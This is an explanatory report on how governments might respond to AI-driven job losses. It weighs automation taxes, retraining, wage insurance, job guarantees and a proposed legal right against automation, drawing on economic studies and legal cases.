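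The case for a high tax comes from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Dismissed workers spend less, and every company that sells to them loses revenue. If seven insurers share a market, the one that dismisses a handler gets the whole saving but bears only a seventh of the lost sales. All seven therefore automate more than is good for them as a group, even if they can see it happening. The tax that corrects this is

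λ × (1 − η) × w × (1 − 1/N)

where *w* is the wage, η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits, λ is the share of their income that workers spend in the sector, and *N* is the number of companies. The two economists use 0.5 for λ, 0.3 for η and 7 companies as an illustration. At a wage of 50,000, the tax is 15,000 a year for each job.

In this model, each additional job is harder to automate than the last. Suppose that fitting the software to the last of the office's 100 jobs would cost an extra 50,000. The tax would then reduce the number of jobs the insurer automates from 75 to 45, and the state would collect 675,000 a year.

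Other measures work less well in the model. A tax on profits takes the same share of whatever the insurer earns, so the most profitable number of jobs to automate is still 75. A basic income goes to people with and without jobs, so it doesn't change that number either. Severance pay helps somewhat, because it makes each dismissal more expensive and gives the handlers money to spend, but it closes the gap only if it replaces all the lost spending.

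The weak point is the value of λ, since nobody spends half her income on insurance. If handlers spent 5 percent of their income on it, the correct tax would be 1,500 a year, not 15,000. The argument is more plausible for the economy as a whole, where workers spend most of their income on something. But owners spend their profits too, and a central bank can respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and the formula would give a negative tax, meaning the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think η is unlikely to exceed 1, because in the past displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

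### What exactly would the government tax?

Many economists dislike taxes on business inputs, the things companies use to produce other things. A 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that governments should tax what people earn and buy instead, because taxing inputs makes companies produce less with the same resources. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, follow this advice while people are still the main consumers. They would tax AI services only when somebody buys them for personal use, through the existing value-added or sales tax. They would mostly keep taxes on computing power and robots for a later stage, when AI systems themselves absorb a growing share of resources.

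That plan would tax a person's chatbot subscription but not an insurer's claims software. It might be a sensible way to raise money, but it would not slow deployment.

Rebelo and his colleagues object that the theorem assumes a government can tax different kinds of worker differently even when they earn the same, which no real government can do. Acemoglu and his colleagues accept that an ideal tax system would leave automation alone, but note that the American system is far from ideal. Korinek and Lockwood themselves allow an exception for a tax on technologies that replace labour, because it might lead inventors to work on tools that make people more productive. That could be worth some lost output where redistributing income is costly. The tax would have to come early, because once AI can do nearly everything, there is little left for such tools to improve.

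Deciding what to tax is a more practical problem. Several proposals would tax *tokens*, the small units of text that AI models process and that suppliers usually charge for. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman objected to one such plan because a million tokens may be spam or a valuable legal analysis, and because the same text can take two or three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxing only the use of outside models would give larger companies a reason to build their own. A payroll tax for machines fails too, because nobody knows the "pay" of an AI system that does parts of forty people's jobs.

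Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax office, unlike rival companies, can demand payroll records and inspect purchases. Their model also implies that the harm grows with the square of the excess automation, so even a rough tax would remove a good part of the harm. Another option is to tax dismissals, which are much easier to count than tokens. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. But a layoff tax is in effect severance pay that goes to the state. It would miss the new rival with ten supervisors, and it might make employers reluctant to hire, as some dismissal rules did in American states.

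Companies can also avoid some taxes by moving their computing. If the insurer's country taxed data centres or chips, the insurer could run its software abroad at almost no extra cost. A tax based on how a company serves its local customers would be harder to escape, especially in a licensed business such as insurance, where the regulator can ask how the company settles claims. Such a tax would work much worse for translation or software, which suppliers can sell from abroad without a local office.

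### What governments have done so far

South Korea has come closest to a robot tax, although it did not impose one. In 2017 its government moved to cut a tax credit for companies that invested in automation equipment. The credit had been worth 3 to 7 percent of the investment, and the cut was at most two percentage points. The country went on to have the most industrial robots per factory worker in the world. The cut was too small to be expected to have much effect, so this doesn't prove that such measures fail. Dizikes notes that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

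Members of the US Congress have proposed several taxes on AI, most of them in 2026. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August, would tax large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI, whichever brings in more. The rates would start at 2 and 3 percent and rise when unemployment goes above 5 percent, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would fund a new agency that creates jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

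The bill aims partly to offset the tax advantage of automating a job, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), but it would offset very little of it. If the insurer's supplier passed on a 3 percent tax in full, the software would cost an extra 300 a year per job, compared with 12,750 in taxes on a handler's pay. The 10 percent token tax that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company is willing to pay would add only about 1,000.

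Under the bill's one rule aimed at employers, a company that runs an open-weight model, which anyone may download, pays the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This would close a loophole, but the tax office would have to decide why a company's payroll fell, much as a Spanish judge has to decide why a worker was dismissed when the employer blames software.

Most of the other plans target AI companies, their profits or their buildings. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. Senator Ron Wyden wants an excise tax on data centres, with some of the revenue going to displaced workers. Senator Mark Kelly's "AI Horizon Fund" would use technology companies' profits to deal with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). These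 plans might raise a lot of money, which the federal government has good reason to seek because about three-quarters of its tax revenue comes from labour, but they would hardly affect the insurer's decision.

Congress has passed none of these taxes, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Ramzanali cites a poll for the campaign group Working Families Power in which 69 percent of working-class voters favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI, but legislators have done the least to draft that kind of tax.

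The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* that plans for such a tax rest on overconfident predictions about how technology will change work. A tax rate that rises with unemployment answers this objection fairly well, because it would stay low if the predictions turned out to be wrong.

### A tax and a right in practice

With a tax, parliament sets a price on automation and the employer decides whether to pay it. With a right against unfair dismissal, a judge reviews a single dismissal afterwards, and with prior authorisation, an official reviews a whole layoff beforehand. A tax is simpler, but it can't distinguish a 61-year-old handler in a town with no other employer from a 25-year-old handler in a city with many, as an official or a judge sometimes can.

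Only the state can enforce a tax. The handler cannot sue if the insurer that replaced her evades the tax, or if the government spends the revenue on roads. Zhou, the quality supervisor in Hangzhou, had his own legal claim and won money. But employers would find a tax harder to challenge than a right. The Greek veto over layoffs failed in court partly because its criteria were vague, whereas a tax rate is precise. Judges also tend to give parliaments a lot of room on taxation. They might give less if the tax were four times the price of the software, because it would work as a ban, and an employer could argue that it disproportionately limits the freedom to conduct a business.

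A tax is also easier to repeal. A government can cut the rate in its next budget, whereas a state that weakens dismissal protection must justify the change under the UN Covenant's presumption against retrogression. This suits economists who think the best tax is temporary. But Rebelo and his colleagues note that a later government would be tempted to keep taxing robots after the planned date to help the routine workers of the day. Employers may also wait for a tax to end, which they would not do with a constitutional rule.

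A state could use a tax to carry out a right. The UN Covenant leaves the choice of means largely to states, so a government could present an automation tax that pays for training and income support as one of its steps towards the right to work. The link could be more direct in Brazil, where Article 7 of the constitution lists protection against automation among workers' rights and leaves the details to legislation. Some Brazilian lawyers have proposed implementing this protection through a tax. The constitution generally forbids the government to reserve ordinary taxes for a particular purpose, so a levy for displaced workers would probably have to be a social contribution, like the charges that employers already pay on wages. Workers' constitutional protection would then take the form of a fund, and they would still have no claim against the employer who replaced them.

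## What do retraining, wage insurance and job guarantees achieve?

A government can also leave automation alone and spend money on the people who lose their jobs, whether or not it taxes AI to do so. Training and compensation are also the measures the UN Covenant most clearly provides for. Measured results vary widely. In the United States, wage insurance paid for itself, and some training programmes built around particular industries raised earnings for years, but ordinary federal training had no clear effect. Unlike a job guarantee, training and wage insurance depend on other employers hiring.

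### Two years of retraining

From 1962 to 2022 the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for their training and extended their unemployment benefits while they stayed in training. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor, where an investigator decided whether imports or a move abroad had caused the layoff.

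*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) studies about 300,000 displaced workers whose cases for US Trade Adjustment Assistance were assigned, largely by chance, to more or less lenient investigators. This made it possible to compare otherwise similar people. Those who took up the benefits gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, the programme also made workers 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market.

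The earnings gap between the two groups narrowed each year, and after ten years they earned the same. Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date, because the gains faded only in states where training was short. The benefits cost about $25,000 a year per worker for two years, and that total is roughly what the worker gained over ten years. Hyman estimates a return of between 0 and 9.1 percent a year and regards this as a lower bound, partly because some of the workers might otherwise have gone on to disability benefits.

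Trade Adjustment Assistance would be an awkward model for people displaced by AI, because eligibility depended on the cause of the layoff. About 40 percent of petitions failed, and investigators often had to separate the effect of imports from the effect of new machines in the same plant. Officials running an AI version would have to decide whether AI caused each of thousands of layoffs, a question that judges in Las Palmas and Bilbao took months to decide for one worker. A programme open to everyone who loses a job avoids this question but costs more.

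### The national experiment

Most American job seekers get much less support than TAA offered. TAA spent about $20,700 on each of its 21,286 participants in 2021, according to figures in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). The main federal employment programmes serve about 7 million people for $1.8 billion, or about $260 each.

The research firm Mathematica tested two of these programmes in an unusually large experiment, reported in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. Between November 2011 and April 2013, it randomly divided more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas into three groups. One group could use only the basic services of a job centre, such as its resource room. A second could also get help from staff, including assessments, workshops and individual advice. The third could get all this and funded training.

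Over the next 30 months, the offer of funded training made no significant difference to employment or earnings. Only 41 percent of the people in the third group who trained for a particular occupation found work in it. Help from staff, by contrast, raised earnings by about $7,100 over 30 months according to surveys, and by about $3,300 over 36 months according to administrative records. The lower figure is probably more reliable, because the records covered everyone in the experiment and did not rely on memory. Even that is a large gain, since people in the second group had received, on average, only 27 more minutes of individual help than those in the first, along with more workshops and assessments. The extra tax they paid more than covered the cost.

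The result on training is weaker than it looks. Many people who could not get federal money paid for a course themselves or found another funder, so 41 percent of the second group trained, compared with 50 percent of the third. If training had raised each trainee's earnings by 10 percent, that gap of nine percentage points would have raised the third group's average earnings by less than 1 percent relative to the second's, a difference that would have been hard to detect even in this experiment.

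### Training for one industry

Sector-based programmes choose an industry that is short of staff, work with its employers, and train people for specific jobs there. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised trials of eight such programmes with 6,465 participants. In the year after training, earnings were 14 to 38 percent higher than in the control groups. In the three trials with long follow-ups, they were still 12 to 34 percent higher in the last year measured, five to eleven years after the start. The gains came mainly from moving into better-paid jobs, and less from working more.

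| Programme | Industry | Training | Cost per person | Gain in yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, New York | IT | 15 weeks | $4,459 | 26% in year 2 |
| Project QUEST, San Antonio | health care | 1 to 3 years | about $10,500, plus college costs | 15% in year 11 |
| Year Up, several cities | IT, business and finance | 1 year, half of it an internship | $23,135 | 34% in year 5 |
| St. Nick's Alliance, New York | environmental clean-up | 5 to 12 weeks | $7,527 | little in year 2 |

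The choice of industry explains much of the difference. St. Nick's Alliance placed its trainees in the jobs it had trained them for, but those jobs paid no better than other jobs.

Most of these programmes serve only a few thousand people a year, according to the American think tank AEI. If AI displaced a million clerks in a year, the United States would need several hundred such programmes, which would be difficult to achieve.

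Applicants for the training had to pass reading and maths tests, sometimes a drug test, and often a series of interviews that screened out less motivated people. The trials included only applicants who passed this screening, so nobody knows how well the training would work for those who did not. This may matter less for the insurer's claims handlers, who can presumably read well, than for many other workers.

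Retraining programmes depend on employers, who have little time for them. American Institutes for Research (2025) compared how ten successful and ten unsuccessful programmes worked with employers, because most experts consider these relationships critical. They are local and take years to build. Project QUEST began after a major employer in San Antonio closed, and it has stayed there despite offers of money to open elsewhere.

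Providers also have to spend money on expanding before they enrol more students. In *Employment Programs Work*, an MDRC researcher describes providers that ran out of phone lines and software licences, struggled to recruit staff, and had to explain to funders why spending had risen before enrolment did. Some newer programmes have also done worse. Three recent trials of health care training found no detectable gain in earnings after three years, apparently because the jobs paid less and the control groups had trained nearly as much.

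A trainee may also take a job that another applicant would have got. Katz and his colleagues think this problem is small in industries short of staff. They cite a French experiment in which help with job search mostly shifted jobs from one person to another where unemployment was high, but not where it was low.

### Wage insurance

Many displaced workers could find a job quickly if they accepted lower pay. Wage insurance temporarily makes up part of the difference. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 or over without requiring them to retrain. It paid half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total, if the new job paid no more than $50,000. A worker who went from earning $50,000 to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year.

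Because the rule began at 50, Hyman, Kovak and Leive could compare people just above that age with people just below it, using records on 76,500 workers. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the economists subtracted the jump they saw at the same age among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

During the first two years, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar ineligible workers, who had caught up by the fourth year. Ineligible workers earned $68,630 over the four years. Eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, and spent nearly four months less out of work.

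The economists found no sign that wage insurance pushed people into bad jobs, judging by wages, the size and age of the new employer, and how long the job lasted. Theory suggests that a subsidy for low-paid jobs should have that effect. Their explanation is that people who stay unemployed for longer get worse offers. Eligible workers were more willing to accept a low wage, but they also searched sooner and harder, before their prospects had declined, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Wage insurance did not move people into growing industries, although its supporters had hoped it would.

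The government made money on wage insurance. Higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits were worth $10,818 per eligible worker, against perhaps $3,100 in subsidies and administration. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia by three of the same economists, suggested that in the long run wage insurance does about as much for employment and earnings as training under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

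The good result comes from a programme with little more than 30,000 recipients in twelve years. Employers did not know which applicants were eligible, so they couldn't offer them lower wages. If everyone had wage insurance, some employers would probably cut the wages they offered and so gain part of the subsidy. Similar schemes in Canada and Germany achieved little, perhaps because Canada required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and Germany made them apply for the subsidy before starting a job.

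The American terms would not be very generous to an insurer's claims handler who earned 50,000 and can find only a job at 30,000. She would receive half the gap, or 10,000 a year, so she would reach the limit after one year and then have only her salary of 30,000. A beginner whom the insurer never hired would get nothing, because she has no previous wage to insure.

### Help before the dismissal takes effect

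Workers in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program usually waited for an investigator's decision before any help began. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a think tank's proposal for the age of AI, makes speed one of its three principles.

Sweden is the usual example of a faster system. Employers and unions there jointly run job security councils under collective agreements. The council for white-collar staff in private companies dates from 1974, and the one for manual workers from 2004. Employers usually pay well under 1 percent of their payroll, whether or not they are laying anyone off. At half a percent, the insurer with 200 handlers would pay 50,000 a year, the cost of one handler.

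When a Swedish company plans layoffs, it must first negotiate with the union, but the company makes the final decision. Workers then get one to six months' notice, depending on their length of service. During that time, a council adviser can start helping them with applications, training or starting a business. The OECD found that about 85 percent of displaced Swedish workers had a new job within a year, a higher share than in the other countries it studied.

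The councils may deserve less credit than they usually get. The economist Josefine Andersson compared manual workers who had just enough service to qualify for a council's help with those who had slightly too little. The help did not reduce workers' risk of unemployment, the time they spent unemployed or their loss of income, although their next job lasted longer. Her study covered only people with short service, who may need help least. Sweden's long notice periods and plentiful vacancies could explain much of the success credited to the councils.

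Since 2022, Swedes with a long enough work history have also been able to study for up to 44 weeks while receiving a large part of their pay, without losing their jobs first. A claims handler who expects software to take over her work could therefore retrain while the insurer still employs her. Unlike the French works councils, the Swedish system doesn't delay deployment, which is probably one reason employers support it.

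### The state as employer

A job guarantee comes closest to what the French workers demanded in 1848. India has run the largest one. Under a 2005 law, the government had to offer every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Anyone who applied and got no work within 15 days could claim an allowance, so the right was enforceable in court, at least in theory.

In recent years, participating households averaged about 50 days of work, and only about 7 percent reached 100 days. Budgets ran short, wages arrived late, and local officials often failed to record applications, which also meant they did not have to pay the allowance.

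Where the state did deliver, the benefits went well beyond the wages it paid. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform in Andhra Pradesh that used biometric cards to pay workers in the job guarantee more reliably. The government introduced the cards in randomly chosen areas first. The earnings of participating households rose by about 14 percent, and 86 percent of the increase came from work outside the scheme. With a dependable alternative, labourers could hold out for better pay from farmers and other private employers. This is the best evidence that a right to a job from the state can put pressure on private employers, though only over wages.

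A new law replaced the guarantee on 1 July 2026. It raises the limit to 125 days (The Pioneer, *VB-G RAM G Act comes into force*, 2026). The average daily wage rose by over 10 percent to 327.4 rupees (IANS, *VB-G RAM G Act Takes Effect Nationwide with 10% Wage Hike*, 2026). At that wage, a household that received all 125 days of work would earn about 41,000 rupees a year.

It may well not get them. The states must now find 40 percent of the money, and some object, according to The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*. The old system was supposed to provide money wherever people asked for work. Nair (2026), in *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework*, describes the new one as a decisive shift away from that approach.

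The central government has allocated 957 billion rupees. If that has to last a year, and the states' share roughly covers materials and administration, it would pay for about 2.9 billion days of work. Nearly 60 million households worked under the old law in a typical recent year. If as many take part, each would again get about 50 days on average. If the budget limits how much work people receive, the government can raise the guarantee by a quarter without spending more.

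India's guarantee would be of little use to a call-centre worker in Bengaluru who lost her job to a chatbot, because it covers rural households and manual work. A small Austrian experiment came closer to what she would need. In October 2020, Lower Austria's public employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl. The town includes Marienthal, the subject of a classic 1930s study of unemployment after its textile factory closed.

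Participation was voluntary. People spent eight weeks in preparation, then took either a subsidised job with a private employer or a job in a social enterprise the project had set up, such as renovating furniture or looking after public spaces. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 participants to start either immediately or four months later, and also compared the town with similar towns.

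Participants had more income and security. They also reported more structure in their day, more social contact and a higher standing in the community. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply. The employment service put the cost at just under 30,000 euros per participant per year, about what it estimates a year of unemployment costs the state.

The experiment covered 62 people in one small town, so it can't show how a national programme would affect wages or private hiring. The job offer was also not a legal right, so the service could end it when the pilot finished, and did so in 2024.

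### If AI takes the next job too

Governments have begun to respond to AI specifically, mostly with training. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Labor to use existing funds to retrain people displaced by AI. The British government and a group of technology companies want to train 10 million workers in basic AI skills by 2030. The EU's fund for displaced workers covers job losses from automation, normally when at least 200 people lose their jobs. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to people facing dismissal. None of these schemes seems to have published measured results.

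Some evidence suggests that retraining helps workers more when it does not prepare them for another occupation highly exposed to AI. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only job search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained about $1,470 a quarter. These trainees were most often customer service staff, cashiers and office clerks, one of the economists told Harvard Gazette (2025). Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained 29 percent less than those who trained for something more general.

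In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gains for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from people who moved into occupations that AI affects less, and a smaller part came from new courses in using AI.

Those figures are much better than the national experiment's result for the same kind of training, but they probably overstate the gains. The sample includes only people who had earnings both before and after the course, so it leaves out anyone who trained and found no work. Caseworkers also chose who could train. The gains were largest when employers were very short of staff, whereas the experiment took place when unemployment was around 8 percent, which is closer to the conditions that mass displacement by AI would create.

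So retraining works best when few people need it. It could still help the insurer's handlers if AI took over claims but not nursing, building or repair work. However, if every displaced clerk trained as a nurse or an electrician, wages in those jobs would fall, reducing the gains from retraining. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* offers some reassurance, finding that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million Americans most exposed to AI work in occupations whose members are relatively well placed to change jobs. But the paper's index measures what workers bring to a move, such as their skills, and not whether there will be vacancies.

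AI could also make new skills lose their value sooner. TAA's gains took ten years to fade. If they faded in five, workers would gain about half as much from training that cost the same. AI poses a different risk to the sector-based programmes, because two of the best, Per Scholas and Year Up, got much of their success from IT and office jobs. Per Scholas has changed its courses before, from repairing computers in the early 2000s to broader IT skills a decade later, and both versions worked. It would now have to change faster, and perhaps leave IT.

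Wage insurance should work better than retraining as AI displaces workers, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which occupations will survive. The subsidy also grows as the worker's new wage falls. The scheme would save the state less if jobs became harder to find, since the savings come from people returning to work early, and it would fail if there were no jobs to take.

A job guarantee is the only one of these measures that would still work if AI did most paid work more cheaply than people. The government would have to keep paying people for work that a machine could do, or find work in which it matters that a person does it, such as keeping lonely people company. The Austrian results suggest that participants would value such a job for more than the money. At the cost per job in Gramatneusiedl, a million guaranteed jobs would cost about 30 billion euros a year. Savings on unemployment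 could offset nearly all of this, but only if the state still collected enough tax from other people's wages to pay unemployment benefits.

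## Is there a good case for a new right against automation?

There is a fairly good case for requiring employers to look hard for alternatives before they replace people with machines, but a weak case for a right that would prevent the replacement. Work gives people things that money can't easily replace, but when a machine saves a lot, a government can usually provide those things more cheaply by paying for other work than by blocking the machine.

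### Who would owe what to whom

The South African political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat makes the best-known proposal in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*. His right would protect our abilities to work, to know the source of the content we consume, and to make our own decisions, though only the first concerns jobs. A company that automates would have a legal duty, or at least a public incentive, to "exhaust all possibilities of saving affected labor and wages". So the employer would owe the duty to the workers it plans to replace, and the state would have to impose it.

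In a longer version, *Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (Bhorat, 2023) refers to preserving labour "and/or" wages, so an employer could perhaps comply by paying people whose work it no longer needs. Bhorat also says the right need not start as something a state enforces. In 2016 the South African supermarket chain Pick n Pay tried out self-service tills, and dropped them soon after the country's largest union federation threatened a boycott. Most workers don't have such a powerful federation behind them.

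The duty's effect depends on how strictly "exhaust" is read. On a mild reading, an insurer that wanted to replace 200 claims handlers would have to offer them training and vacant posts, and shorten hours, before it dismissed anyone. French and Dutch employers already have to do much of this. On a strict reading, a profitable insurer could never dismiss them, because it could always afford to keep them. The Conseil constitutionnel struck down a similar French rule of 2001, which allowed layoffs only to save the company. Bhorat calls his right "qualified", so he probably means something milder.

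The sociologist Riccardo Campa (2025), in *Human Right to Work and Humanlike AI at Work*, also starts from the human right to work but places the duty on the state. He accepts that nobody can force companies to hire workers they don't need, so he argues that governments should create public jobs or pay everyone a basic income. He gives two moral reasons. First, people born today can't farm, build or even fish without permission, because others already own or control nearly everything, so governments must make sure that everyone finds work or a living. Second, workers' taxes paid for the schools and research that made the new machines possible, so it is unjust if workers lose their livelihoods to those machines.

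Both arguments support a claim to a share of the gains, much like the right to benefit from science, but not a claim to a particular job. The claims handler helped to pay for AI research, but so did the insurer's customers.

Other recent demands are either narrower or vaguer. The labour-rights assessment that Santoro and Stone proposed in 2026 would require employers to study how AI affects their staff, but not to keep anyone on. The Hangzhou court went further by stating that companies may not lay people off merely because technology has progressed, but its statement does not stop them from using the technology.

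### An argument for something stronger

An advocate of a right that keeps machines out of some jobs would need to defend four claims:

1. Work gives people important goods besides income.
2. Income support cannot replace those goods.
3. The law can preserve them by keeping people in jobs that machines could do.
4. Restricting machines is a proportionate way to do so.

The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argue for the first claim in *The goods of work (other than money!)*. They name four goods: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, doing things together with others as equals, and winning social recognition. A job can supply some of these without the others. A gravedigger contributes a great deal but may have no company or recognition, while some bankers before the 2008 crash had skilled work, colleagues and status but contributed little or nothing.

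The philosopher John Danaher argues in his 2019 book *Automation and Utopia* that people should welcome automation, provided they get an income without working. He thinks paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, because employers have too much power over them, jobs are insecure, pay is unfairly distributed and work takes over the rest of life. Many workers say they dislike their jobs.

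Gheaus and Herzog can agree with much of this. They discuss the harms of work themselves and claim only that it matters who gets the good jobs. That is a problem for a general right against automation, because such a right would protect bad jobs along with good ones. At Foxconn, the company that assembles iPhones, many people blamed gruelling conditions for a series of worker suicides in 2010. By 2016 robots had replaced 60,000 of its workers. A right that kept those workers on the assembly line would have been of doubtful benefit to them, unless the alternative was no income at all.

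### Can money replace a job?

Gheaus, in *On what we should get out of work (other than money!)*, writes that, as things stand, no redistribution of money would give most people "a decent shot at the goods of work". The limit to present conditions matters, since she and Herzog argue that people find these goods mainly in their jobs because jobs take up most of their time. Someone with a full-time job and children can hardly become a good cellist in the evenings. A displaced claims handler would have the time if she received a decent income for life.

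It also matters whether "work" means a paid job. In an essay on the website of IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, Danaher distinguishes paid work from human activity in general and argues only against paid work. A volunteer who runs a food bank contributes to society and has colleagues without being paid. *Good Work* argues that work can be a genuine good because many people want to spend some of their time doing something for others. People can do that without an employer.

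Recognition is harder to find outside employment, at least while most other people have jobs. Participants in the Austrian job guarantee felt they had higher standing in the community, and their pay was probably only part of the reason. So the second claim is roughly true of an unemployed person when most others work, but it would be less true if most people had stopped working and nobody asked what they did for a living.

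### Can a law give someone self-respect?

In 1988 the social theorist Jon Elster raised an objection to the right to work that has troubled its defenders since. He argued that people get self-respect from a job as a by-product of making something that others want. If the government creates a job just to give someone self-respect, she will know that nobody needed the work and won't get self-respect from it.

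A protected job differs somewhat from an invented one, because policyholders still want their claims settled. But the handler would know that software could do her work for a fifth of the price, and that the insurer kept her because it had to. If her job became checking claims that the software had already settled correctly, Elster's objection would apply in full.

The Austrian project is some evidence against the strongest version of his argument. Everyone in town knew why those jobs existed, and the participants still felt better regarded. But the work was useful and the experiment was small. Self-respect is also only one of the benefits of work, and a handler whose job is protected could still enjoy her colleagues and be proud of her judgement.

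In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson defended public provision of work as a way to help badly off people, some of whom would gain more from a job than from the same amount of cash. Some philosophers instead hold that each person, not society, is responsible for the quality of her own working life, as Arneson (1998) notes in *Work, philosophy of*. But even if Arneson is right, his argument supports funding jobs rather than keeping machines out of existing ones, because a public employer can create useful work without stopping the insurer from automating.

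### When restricting machines is worth the cost

A measure is proportionate if it serves a good enough aim, it works, no milder measure would do, and it imposes no greater burden than the aim justifies. Whether it meets the fourth condition depends mostly on how much the machine would save.

Suppose the handler costs 50,000 euros a year and the software 10,000. A law that keeps her in her job costs the insurer or its customers 40,000 a year. A guaranteed job of the Austrian kind costs a little under 30,000. If the government let the insurer automate and taxed away 30,000 of the saving, the claims would still get settled, the handler would have other work, and 10,000 would be left over. She would probably lose pay, and she would lose the use of skills she had built up over years, which Gheaus and Herzog would count as a real loss. But it's hard to see why others should pay so much to prevent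 it when some of the leftover money could go to her.

If the software instead costs 42,000, keeping her costs only 8,000 a year, far less than any public job. A limit on machines is therefore easiest to defend where they save little money, but a moderate automation tax would have much the same effect there without a new right.

Bhorat gives another reason to keep people in some jobs, which doesn't depend on how the work benefits them. Pilots who rely on automated equipment can lose the mental skills they need to fly manually, and doctors who depend on diagnostic systems may lose some of their own judgement. Passengers and patients need those skills when the system fails. This is a good argument for making enough people practise, but not for keeping every pilot or doctor employed. It also wouldn't protect a claims handler's job, because an insurer whose software fails can usually pay its customers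 a few days late.

### Does protection drive out the jobs it protects?

*What Should We Do After Work?*, a 2018 proposal for employment law by the American law professor Cynthia Estlund, starts from the costs that the law already adds to human labour. Employers pay payroll taxes and insurance for their workers, and workers can sue them. Robots bring none of these costs. A banker told a US Labor Department conference in 2015 that some chief executives would "do anything possible" to avoid hiring another full-time employee. The banker said they ask first whether they can automate the job, then whether they can outsource it, then whether a contractor could do it.

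Health insurance shows the size of the problem. In 2016 the average family policy through an American employer cost $18,142, of which the worker paid $5,277. The employer paid the other $12,865, about a quarter of a $50,000 salary.

Estlund would sort workers' protections by whether the employer has to provide them. Safety rules, bans on discrimination and limits on working hours must stay with the employer, because only the employer can prevent the harm. Health insurance could move to general taxation. For family leave, the employer would keep the job open and a public fund would pay the worker. She would keep employers responsible for each benefit until its replacement was ready. Poorer workers and freelancers would gain most, since they often have no benefits through a job now.

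She admits that the change would slow automation only a little, but she argues that slower automation gives people time to learn new skills and legislatures time to act. Some of her opponents hold that employers deserve to bear these costs. She shares the intuition but thinks that acting on it is self-defeating once employers can avoid the costs by buying machines.

Estlund cannot detach a right against automation from the job, because only the employer can decide not to replace someone. Her objection applies more strongly to new applicants than to current workers. The right makes it more expensive for the insurer to replace its current handlers with software, so it may well protect them. But like any other firing cost, it also gives the insurer a reason to use software instead of hiring the next applicant.

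In *Will Robots Automate Your Job Away?* (2021), Ewan McGaughey, a legal scholar at King's College London, argues that workers don't have to choose between protection and jobs. He accepts that machines can make particular jobs redundant, but argues that mass unemployment results from laws and policies that let owners of capital hold back investment in jobs. After the Second World War, 42 percent of British workers, including soldiers and munitions workers, had to move to other work. Government policy aimed at full employment, and unemployment stayed between 1.2 and 2.7 percent until 1971. In the United States, 88 percent of horses lost their work to the motor car over 45 years, but people, unlike horses, can change the laws that affect their employment.

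He also compares how much unemployment rose in recent crises. In the financial crisis, it rose by 5.3 percentage points in the United States, where employers can dismiss people at will, by 2.8 in Britain and by 0.8 in Germany. In the pandemic, it rose by 11.5, 1 and 0.9 points respectively. German works councils negotiated shorter hours to avoid layoffs, and the state subsidised the lost pay.

The pandemic figures exaggerate the difference, because statisticians counted a British worker on furlough as employed and an American on temporary layoff as unemployed. The larger problem is that furlough preserves jobs that will return, whereas a claims handler replaced by software has no job to return to. The post-war comparison assumes that displaced people can move to work that machines can't do, an assumption McGaughey defends by claiming that computers will not develop cognitive functions. METR's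 results on long software tasks make that claim look badly out of date.

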